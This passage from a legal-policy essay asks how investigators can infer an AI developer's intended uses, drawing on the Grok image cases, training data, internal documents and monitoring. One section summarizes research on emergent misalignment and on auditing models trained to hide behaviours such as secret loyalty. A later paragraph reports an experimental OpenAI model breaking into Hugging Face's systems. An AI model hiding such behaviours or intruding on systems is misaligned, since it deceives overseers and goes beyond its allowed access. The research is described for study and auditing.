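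The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated. It estimated that Grok users had posted about three million sexualized images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, of which 23,000 appeared to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but that is an estimate corresponding to about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

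These figures describe what people did with Grok, and more evidence is needed to show what its developer wanted. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X Corp. and affiliated companies over the images. Oregon relies partly on a "Spicy" mode in Grok's image tool, which let users turn AI-generated images into sexualized video clips. The state alleges that the mode was part of an effort to stand out from competitors and attract users, and that Grok lacked standard protections such as adequate filters on prompts and outputs. Oregon's attorney general said the companies considered the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug".

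The companies reply that the people who made these images broke the terms of service and worked hard to get round the safeguards. The companies also say they tightened those safeguards promptly. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Like any adult mode, "Spicy" is good evidence that the developer wanted sexual content, but much weaker evidence that it wanted images of real people who had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still produced sexualized images when users stated outright that the people in them had not consented. This weakens the companies' account of determined wrongdoers, because these users did not disguise their requests. A chatbot that complies with such requests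 has poor safeguards, although that might be because the company was in a hurry.

Vergnolle concludes that the company deliberately left Grok without guardrails, which it "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. Such a small team is at least as consistent with neglecting the risk as with welcoming the images, whereas removing a working filter would suggest that the company welcomed them.

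A survivor's proposed class action alleges that xAI knowingly allows Grok to create abusive images and then trains it on them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If a court found that engineers had selected those images for training, this would be far stronger evidence of intended use than abusive material in a web crawl. The evidence would be weaker if an automatic system had fed all of Grok's output back into training and nobody had looked at it. No court has made a finding either way.

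Most of the official proceedings do not depend on what xAI wanted. As of early December 2026, the European Commission was still investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle notes that X has produced three annual reports under that law without assessing Grok as a risk. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its own investigation in January and by mid-October was deciding whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content. Oregon accuses the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safety and of "unconscionable" practices.

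*UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Jess Asato, a Labour MP, wants the court to order permanent safeguards. The same month, xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a man in South Carolina of making sexual abuse images of children with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). That lawsuit is slight evidence of what the company wanted in January, because by July any company in its position had good reason to blame users.

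### Reading a purpose from behaviour

Experiments with fine-tuning suggest that it is risky to infer a developer's intent from a model's behaviour without seeing the training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) credit Betley and colleagues (2025) with the first demonstration of "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task, such as writing computer code with security flaws, makes it misbehave in many unrelated ones. An investigator who didn't know how the model had been trained could easily conclude that its developer had wanted a malicious chatbot.

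Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is. They reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-source models showed it consistently across training runs with different random starting points. Larger models were more susceptible. Copies of the models saved during training showed that the wider misbehaviour appeared late, after a model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on medical data, stopping early avoided a spread of untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

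Two developers could use the same dataset for the same reason, and one could end up with a broadly misbehaving model because it chose a larger model or trained for longer. Neither choice shows that the developer wanted the misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect avoidable. If they are right, that would help a claimant argue that the developer was careless.

Other evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is harder to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule for one narrow task. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none that kept the model better behaved without doing worse at the task. They could also predict how well aligned the models' answers to test questions would be after fine-tuning from the models' internal activity on those questions beforehand. Some apparent effects of fine-tuning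 therefore depend on the model's earlier state, which a different company may have produced.

Conversely, a developer may have hidden a purpose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models to test ways of finding such a purpose. They trained each model to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator then tried to uncover the behaviour with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write widely varied prompts.

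The investigator's success varied greatly with the training method. It did better against models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, which are texts an AI wrote for the purpose, than against models that had learned from examples of the behaviour itself. Hidden behaviours were even harder to find in models that had been better trained not to confess them. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the developer planted no such behaviour, especially if the developer knew how to hide it. The model's own answer is even weaker evidence. If Larkfield's chatbot replies that it is not for recruitment, that may only show that Larkfield trained it to give that answer.

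Unlike a court, these researchers also knew what there was to find, because they had planted the behaviours. An outside investigator who finds that a model favours one country must still work out whether someone trained it to do so or it picked up the preference from the web. Behaviour can settle that question when it is too specific to be an accident. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot recommends one brand of painkiller in every answer about headaches, even when the user asks for something cheaper, and Larkfield owns shares in the manufacturer. Training on web text would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Flattery, bad medical advice and bias against older applicants all have common innocent causes, so the investigator would need the data, the scoring criteria or the prompt to tell whether the developer intended them.

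### The studios' copy of Midjourney's data

The film studios suing Midjourney will be able to examine its training data. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement on how they will do so. According to PayAuthors' summary, Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It must then copy everything into cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. This includes captions, metadata and any embedding vectors (lists of numbers representing what a picture shows) that Midjourney kept. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios can question that person.

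The captions may matter most for intent. A caption naming a *Star Wars* character proves little if a crawler copied it from a fan's web page with the picture. But if Midjourney's staff had added thousands of such names, the studios could argue that the company wanted its model to draw those characters on request. Comparing versions might also help, for instance if Midjourney had collected more pictures of certain characters after noticing that subscribers asked for them.

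Under *Cox*, such a discovery would not be enough by itself for the studios' contributory claim, because training a model in private does not encourage anybody to infringe. It could still help a court interpret an ambiguous advertisement, and it bears directly on the separate question of whether Midjourney itself copied the studios' work. A court cannot learn from the data why anyone chose them.

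### Tools made or adapted to create abuse images

British lawmakers have created a criminal offence that relies on this kind of evidence. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence in England and Wales "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" sexual abuse images of children, or for facilitating their creation. It will also be an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a model's weights and a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is also guilty.

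Parliament passed equivalent offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the Act became law on 29 April 2026 and that ministers are bringing it into force in stages. According to the official text of Part 5 in late August, none of the three offences was yet in force.

In the United Kingdom, it is already a crime to make child-abuse images but not to have a model specially adapted to make them. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet on the child-abuse measures, explains why the government is changing this. Offenders take an ordinary model, train it on large amounts of abuse imagery or on the likeness of one child, and sometimes sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

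The contrast between a crawl and a chosen dataset is clearest with abuse images. An ordinary image model may be able to produce them because its training data included pictures that the developer never noticed. When somebody fine-tunes a model on a collection of abuse images, there is hardly any innocent explanation other than police work or authorized testing, and the Act provides defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and Ofcom. Fine-tuning on a person's likeness is less conclusive on its own, because a parent could use family photographs to fine-tune a model that makes birthday cards.

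The Act does not exempt AI developers, although the government's factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Courts will apply the words of the Act, so a developer that deliberately optimized its own model for abuse images would commit the offence. The phrase "made or adapted" protects ordinary developers because it excludes a model that is merely capable of producing the images, so the government's assurance is a fair prediction about them.

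The Act does not specify how to establish what a thing was made "for". A court might look at the maker's actual purpose or, as the US Supreme Court did with drug paraphernalia, at the use the object's features suit. Both tests would give the same answer for a model trained on abuse images. Suppliers have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was. Makers and adapters have no such defence, which makes sense because a person can hardly adapt a model for a use without having that use in mind.

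The Act also creates offences for tools that generate fake intimate images of people, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. In October 2026, the Home Office published guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

### When somebody else changes the model

The person who adapts a model often did not build it. Hacker and Holweg argue that a modified model's output is the joint work of the original developer and whoever customized it, and that the customizer's share grows with the extent of the changes. They list six levels of customization, from writing prompts to distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). The table applies these levels to a staffing agency that uses Larkfield's model.

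| Level of change | What the agency does | Evidence that the agency wants to screen applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructs the model to score each applicant from 1 to 10 | Strong |
| Settings | Reduces the randomness of the answers | Very weak |
| Retrieval | Has the model consult a file of past hiring decisions | Moderate to strong |
| Custom chatbot | Combines the prompt and the file under the name "Shortlister" | Strong |
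| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on 3,000 scored applications | Strong |
| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to copy the larger one's answers | Depends on which answers it copies |

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much it reveals about intended use. A single sentence in a prompt can be as clear evidence as weeks of training, while distillation may only show that the agency wanted a cheaper model.

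Hacker and Holweg propose a practical test of responsibility for compliance with the AI Act. The original developer keeps a copy of the unmodified model. When a customized version produces harmful output, an investigator gives both versions the same request. If only the customized version produces harmful output, the customizer is probably at fault. The original developer would generally not be responsible for risks that arise only from someone else's application, unless, for example, it had failed to warn about limitations it knew of.

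This test works well for an obvious change, such as the agency's scoring prompt, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason for caution with fine-tuning. If the state of the original model helps determine how badly it behaves after narrow training, a model can pass every test before fine-tuning and still have contributed to the problem. A careful developer that offers fine-tuning could reduce this uncertainty by testing its model after a few typical changes.

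The AI Act leaves some doubt about whether fine-tuning a general-purpose model makes a company its provider. Article 25 covers changes to high-risk systems and changes of purpose, but does not expressly cover modifying a general-purpose model. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits a provider's obligations after fine-tuning to the modification itself, but does not make clear who has those obligations. Hacker and Holweg think they should fall on the company that makes a significant change. They imagine an organization training one of the most powerful models on hate speech from 4chan, an anonymous message board. If only the original developer could be a provider, nobody would have to assess the new model's dangers, because the original developer had no part in the change and may not know about it.

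Their argument is persuasive, but it requires a way to separate significant changes from trivial ones. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured attempt to anticipate whether the change creates or increases risks. The scanning is essential because training an image model on a few hundred photographs of one child takes little computation, so a threshold alone would treat it as a minor change. They also want European product liability law to draw the line in the same place, so that a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act is also the manufacturer whom an injured person can sue.

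A company can take on a provider's duties without changing the model. According to Hacker and Holweg, an employer whose personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, even if a person checks the results. That reading is strict, but it ties the purpose to the employer's use of ChatGPT, which is where the evidence is. ChatGPT's training data would not show that the employer had decided to screen applicants.

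The original developer's purpose becomes relevant again when it helps modify the model. Suppose the staffing agency uploads its 3,000 scored applications to a fine-tuning service that Larkfield runs. If the service accepts any file and trains the model automatically, the dataset is evidence only of the agency's purpose. If a Larkfield engineer opens the file, corrects the scores and suggests adding more examples of rejected applicants, the dataset is also good evidence that Larkfield meant this version of its model to screen applicants.

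## What do internal documents show, and who can obtain them?

Training data can show what a developer taught its model, but seldom why. Emails, meeting notes and planning documents are more likely to show the reasons. Suppose Larkfield's head of sales tells the engineers that recruitment agencies are the company's best prospects this year, and asks them to improve the rankings but keep any mention of rankings out of the advertisements. That message would be stronger evidence of intended use than Larkfield's public statements.

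Internal documents are persuasive because their writers usually need colleagues to act on them, and a manager who misdescribes the plan to the engineers will get the wrong product. These documents can also explain conduct that looks ambiguous from outside, as the distributors' internal messages did in *Grokster*. But under *Cox* and *Hikma*, a company's private wishes alone do not make it liable.

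### Which records deserve weight

Companies also write down many things they do not intend. A junior Larkfield employee might joke in a chat that the image tool's real market is teenage boys, which shows only what that employee found funny. A safety engineer might explain step by step how someone could turn a classmate's photograph into a sexual image, so that colleagues can prevent it. A product manager might propose a companion app without age checks, and the directors might reject the plan. The rejection is evidence that Larkfield did not intend that use, although Larkfield could no longer claim that nobody had thought of it.

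An investigator can first check who wrote a message. It deserves more weight if the writer decides what the product does, or has the job of advising those who decide. Similarly, the hearsay rules in American federal courts let a claimant use an employee's statement against the employer if the employee made it while working there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job.

The date matters too, as it does under the export rules, because a memo written while the team was building a feature is more reliable than one written after the first complaint. Approval also matters, because it distinguishes what the company decided from what somebody proposed. Often the most useful test is whether the product then changed. If the engineers began training the model on scored job applications two weeks after the sales message, the message evidently had an effect. If nobody had acted on it a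 year later, it looks more like something one manager hoped for.

Safety test reports are easy to mistake for evidence of intent. Suppose that before release, testers try to make Larkfield's chatbot produce sexual images of real people, and report that they succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts. The report proves that Larkfield knew the chatbot could make such images, but it does not suggest that the company wanted them. Say an investigator starts with a 10% probability that Larkfield wants customers who would make these images, and that 60% of developers with that aim would have such a report, compared with 80% of developers without it. Finding the report lowers the probability to about 8%.

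Suppose a director read the report and cancelled the repair because the images were bringing in subscribers. If 20% of developers with the aim and 0.5% of developers without it would leave a record like that, the record alone would raise the probability that this developer had the aim from 10% to about 82%.

### The cigarette makers' papers

The most extensive official attempt to prove intended use from internal documents concerned cigarettes. In August 1996, the FDA announced that it had authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. The law covered products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", but the companies' advertisements made no such claim for nicotine. The FDA's *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996) relied on three kinds of evidence, each of which the agency considered sufficient by itself.

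The agency began with foreseeability, arguing that a reasonable manufacturer would expect a substantial proportion of customers to smoke for nicotine's effects, because major health organizations had recognized it as addictive since 1980. It then cited studies of actual use, in which 77% to 92% of smokers were addicted. Its third kind of evidence was what the companies had said, studied and designed. The agency argued from a dictionary definition that to "intend" something can mean to have it in mind or to design a product for it.

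Three decades of documents supported both meanings. In 1969, Philip Morris's vice president for research told the board that people ultimately smoked because of the smoke's effect on their bodies. Company researchers called the cigarette a "nicotine delivery device". Philip Morris ran 16 studies of nicotine's effects in one year and found that rats would dose themselves with it, a standard sign that a substance is addictive.

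The companies also acted on this knowledge. They put nicotine-rich tobacco in low-tar cigarettes, used filters that removed more tar than nicotine, and added ammonia compounds that made more of the nicotine available to smokers. The filters alone would be ambiguous evidence of intent, because any cigarette maker could sensibly want to remove tar. But William Farone, a former director of applied research at Philip Morris, told the FDA that researchers had made it a "top priority" to reduce tar while keeping nicotine at a pharmacologically active level. His account explains the design and is more credible because the cigarettes fit it.

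R.J. Reynolds, another manufacturer, objected that only statements adopted through a company's formal procedures could show its "institutional intent". The FDA replied that many of the statements came from executives, or from researchers whose job was to find out why people smoke. Philip Morris's chief executive and other senior managers met the company's scientists every month. The agency conceded that a single employee's statement could not outweigh all the other evidence, and relied instead on a consistent pattern across companies and years.

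The FDA had the better argument, because if only formal resolutions counted, a company could hide any purpose by never voting on it. The FDA's foreseeability argument is harder to extend to AI. Larkfield can foresee that a substantial proportion of its users will ask about their health, and by that standard almost every popular chatbot might be a medical device. The argument from research and design would cover fewer products because it requires evidence that the company worked towards the effect.

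The tobacco companies sued. According to the Federalist Society's *Tobacco-Free FDA*, a critical commentary, the trial judge acknowledged that no court had found an intended use without some claim by the manufacturer. He still examined the internal memoranda because he did not think the companies' public statements necessarily settled the question.

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the FDA for a different reason. The majority held that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco as companies customarily sold it. It reasoned that the FDA's statute would have required the agency to ban such a dangerous product, but Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale.

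By then, as Waxman pointed out for the government in *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, the companies no longer disputed what they had known or how they had engineered their products. They still argued that intended use depends on a seller's claims, but the majority did not decide that question. The 1996 determination therefore remains a good model of how to assemble evidence, although it has little authority on whether private papers alone can establish an intended use.

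### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the story, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

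Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the policies prohibited sexualized role play between adults and minors, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently.

The document deserves weight as evidence by most tests. It recorded approval by legal, public policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist, and people used it to build products. This makes the explanation that the passages were a mistake less convincing, but still possible, because a lawyer can approve a long document without studying every example. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that Meta revised the rules only after the press report.

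But the standards are better evidence of what Meta would tolerate than of what it wanted. They stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A company that wanted chatbots to flirt with children would probably reward flirtation in training, while a careless one might only fail to penalize it. The training records could help distinguish the two.

Hawley (2025), writing as chairman of a US Senate subcommittee, asked Meta for evidence that would test its explanation: every draft and final version of the standards, the enforcement instructions, the reports of safety tests and any material prepared for senior leaders. He also asked who had decided to change the rules, when and why. Successive drafts could show whether somebody added the passages by accident or kept them after a colleague objected.

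More documents came out through New Mexico's lawsuit over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described internal records showing that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. The state argued that Meta rejected reasonable protections at his direction.

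The same records contain evidence in Zuckerberg's favour. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors, although he also rejected parental controls. Together, the records suggest that he accepted a risk he had heard about, which is serious but different from wanting the explicit conversations to happen. An investigator who read only the warning, or only his objection to explicit content, would get a misleading picture.

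### How outsiders obtain the papers

New Mexico got the Meta emails through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Lee (2026) reported for the Associated Press that in March 2026 jurors watched Zuckerberg's recorded testimony about what Meta knew from its own research on young users.

A claimant can obtain almost anything relevant through discovery, but usually has to defeat an early motion to dismiss to make full use of it. This is difficult in cases about purpose, because decisions such as *Taamneh* require specific allegations that a company favoured wrongdoers, and the specifics are often in records the claimant has not seen.

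Defendants also dispute what is relevant. Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that Meta resisted New Mexico's request for chatbot records, arguing that they were irrelevant and not covered by an earlier court order. Even after a company produces documents, the public may not see them. Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears* reports that a judge in a related federal case criticized Meta's "shocking" number of requests to keep evidence sealed.

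Whistleblowers can supply documents before anyone sues, and can explain abbreviations, meetings and unwritten decisions that an outsider would miss. The FDA relied on Farone and other former Philip Morris employees for this. But a former employee may hold a grudge or have seen only part of a project, so their account is more reliable when company records support it.

Government agencies can demand records without first filing a lawsuit. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi first reported them in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).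 By 26 October, the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

Asking for marketing and incident records together lets the FTC compare what a company told customers with what it knew. That comparison is useful for a deception claim, which does not require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. The records might also show which uses the company wanted, but the FTC could win its case without establishing that.

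State officials have similar powers. A coalition of attorneys general requested information from OpenAI in June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena over an experimental OpenAI model that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

In Europe, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now request a provider's documentation, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers.

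Annex XI of the Act requires that documentation to include the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimize. This requirement is the closest European counterpart to the export rule on documents from a product's development. It gives an investigator a dated statement of purpose to compare with the company's other documents.

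The Commission's first known questions have been about safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also summarizes an open letter in which several campaign groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. Their concern also applies to declarations of purpose, since a provider can leave a task that matters to its sales team off its list of intended tasks.

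### The Texas Act

Texas's main AI law, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, makes liability depend on intent. In force since 1 January 2026, it bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. If Larkfield's chatbot marked down older applicants because of a bias in its training text, Larkfield would not have broken the discrimination ban.

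Two of the bans require even more, applying only if the developer's "sole intent" was to impair constitutional rights, or to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Larkfield's chatbot also writes letters, so the deepfake ban could hardly apply to it, though it might apply to an app that only undressed people in photographs. The Act also protects a developer when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way.

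Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, though licensing agencies can impose follow-up sanctions. An investigation starts with a complaint submitted through the attorney general's website. According to Tech Policy Press, a single complaint lets the attorney general issue a civil investigative demand without first establishing reasonable suspicion. The Act lists what the attorney general may request in such a demand.

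| What the attorney general may request | Likely value as evidence of purpose |
|---|---|
| A high-level description of purpose, intended use, context and benefits | Low, because the company writes it after a complaint |
| The type of data used for training | High for a chosen dataset, low for a web crawl |
| The categories of data the system processes | Low |
| A high-level description of its outputs | Low |
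| The metrics used to evaluate its performance | Sometimes high, because they show what the company tried to improve |
| Known limitations | Better evidence of knowledge |
| Monitoring and user safeguards | Moderate, or high if the company removed a safeguard |
| Other relevant documents that are reasonably necessary | Potentially the highest |

Most items on the list are descriptions, which a lawyer can draft after reading the complaint. The last item matters more because it could include emails and drafts that help an investigator infer intent. But a company might argue that demanding every email about a product goes beyond what is "reasonably necessary".

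If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to correct it, document the correction and change its internal policies. Otherwise, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable, with daily penalties if the violation continues. The Act does not specify how a company can cure a violation that depends on its intent, since removing a feature does not change why the company built it.

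Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026 (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). The state relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), and did not use its AI law. Among other things, Texas alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm while OpenAI falsely represents it as safe. Under the AI law, Texas would have had to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, but in a deception case it can focus on whether the company's statements were true.

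The older law also lets the attorney general obtain sworn written or oral testimony before suing (Law360, *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, 2026). The Texas Supreme Court recently upheld the power to issue demands under that law (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, *Texas Charts A Course on Investigative Authority*, 2026). Texas has not said why it left the AI law out, but having to prove intent is an obvious disadvantage when the older law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation without that proof.

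### Do these demands discourage honest records?

A cautious company may stop writing frank safety memos if one could become the main exhibit at a trial. Larkfield's lawyers could tell the testers to report by telephone, or to replace "the chatbot undresses classmates" with "image outputs may vary". The engineers would then find it harder to fix the problem, and investigators would have less written evidence.

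Meta's experience gives companies some reason to think that their internal research can be used against them. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that in July 2026 Tennessee told a jury that Meta's employees had learned of harms to teenagers from its systematic research, but that the public "warning never came". Without that research, the state would have had less to quote. Briefly reports that Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, has claimed that the company's legal team interfered with studies of young people's safety. Meta disputes the wider allegations in that case.

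But suppressing bad news carries its own legal risk. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and hiding dangers from the public. If a claimant proves suppression, it may look worse than the warning would have. Suppression is also hard to keep secret in a large company, because employees remember what their managers told them not to write.

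Mandatory documentation addresses the problem more directly. A developer that must record its tests and design choices cannot protect itself by leaving them unrecorded, and careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage for keeping better records than their rivals. But developers write compulsory documents with the regulator in mind. Documents produced under Annex XI may describe the training method accurately but its purpose only in bland terms, so investigators would still want internal emails.

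In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so Larkfield cannot hide a test result by copying a lawyer into the email. Companies may also claim privilege too broadly. In August 2026, states suing Meta asked a judge to make the company review all its privilege claims again, arguing that it could not have applied the wrong standard to only one document, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*. Broad privilege would encourage engineers to be candid with lawyers but would also hide the best evidence of purpose.

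A safe harbour would let investigators read the report but limit its use against the company. Under the Texas Act, a court may not hold a defendant liable for a violation that the defendant discovered through adversarial testing or outside feedback. The protection also covers violations found through internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Best Lawyers notes that the Act does not require companies to keep records, but that a company needs them to claim this protection. This gives developers a reason to write down what they find.

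This safe harbour fits awkwardly in a law about intent. A developer that discovers an unexpected bias in its model has not violated the discrimination rule, because it did not intend the bias. The protection would matter more if one Larkfield manager had secretly ordered the model to give older applicants lower scores and the company's testers had exposed it. The Act, read literally, would protect Larkfield even then, which seems too generous if the manager was its chief executive. The protection would make more sense if it applied only when the company promptly corrected what it found.

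Federal courts already apply a narrower protection, which generally bars a claimant from using a company's later safety improvement to prove that its earlier product was defective or its conduct culpable. This protection usually does not cover the report that led to the improvement.

In disputes about purpose, courts can reduce the problem without a new rule by reading a safety report together with the company's response to it. If Larkfield's testers find that the chatbot makes fake nude images of real people and the engineers fix it within three weeks, the report and the repair together are good evidence that the company did not want the images. In a negligence case, though, a user harmed during those three weeks could still use the report to argue that Larkfield knew of the danger and should have switched the image tool off at once.

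## Does monitoring users turn knowledge into intent?

Safety tests before release suggest how customers might use a model, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can also see how they actually use it. Makers of video recorders and guns never had information this good about their customers. Claimants increasingly argue that a developer that could see a harmful use and kept supplying the service must have accepted that use, or even wanted it.

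### What a developer can see

Developers monitor users mostly with classifiers, programs that score each message or image for signs of violence, self-harm and other dangers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's system as of August 2025. Classifiers automatically blocked some answers that went against the model's safety training. If the system detected someone planning to hurt other people, a small team read the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might call the police. It did not report users at risk of harming themselves, citing their privacy.

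Developers also study usage in aggregate, using software to sort a large sample of conversations into categories and count how many fall into each. Larkfield might learn from such a study that thousands of people ask about medicines, without learning who any of them are. A reviewer who has read a particular customer's messages has much more specific knowledge.

Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse such as running scams or writing malicious software. Such a report proves that the company knew of the misuse by the publication date. But it is also modest evidence that the company did not want the misuse, because it closed the accounts and told the public how they were used.

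Monitoring misses a lot. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that the model's own safeguards could weaken during long conversations. A banned user can open another account. If a business builds Larkfield's model into its own app, Larkfield may receive requests without knowing who wrote them, and its contract may forbid storing them.

Once people download a model's weights, the developer can no longer see how they use it. The developer can count downloads and read what people post online, but this usually gives it only general knowledge that some users misuse the model. Companies have many reasons to publish weights other than to avoid learning about misuse, so publishing them is not in itself wilful blindness. A message proposing to release the weights "so that we never have to see what the customers are doing" would suggest wilful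 blindness.

### A small share of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this share to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably.

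The estimated number of people is strong evidence of knowledge. After publishing it, OpenAI could not plausibly deny knowing that many people in danger confided in ChatGPT, and a claimant could use it to show that some harm was foreseeable. But more than 99.8% of users showed no signs of such danger in a given week, which suggests that ChatGPT was not intended for this use.

Neither figure measures harm. Some of these people were probably looking for help, and any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT answered them badly. In OpenAI's automated grading of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But if ChatGPT answered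 even 1% of the 1.2 million people badly, that would be 12,000 people a week.

The harmful share of use also depends on whether the investigator measures it across all requests or within a single tool. Larkfield's customers request 10 million images each day, and 2,000 of them, or 0.02%, are sexual images of real people. Suppose 1,900 of these come from a separate tool for changing the clothes in a photograph, which people use 5,000 times a day. Then 38% of that tool's use is harmful. The 38% figure is more informative because Larkfield built the tool separately and can withdraw it on its own.

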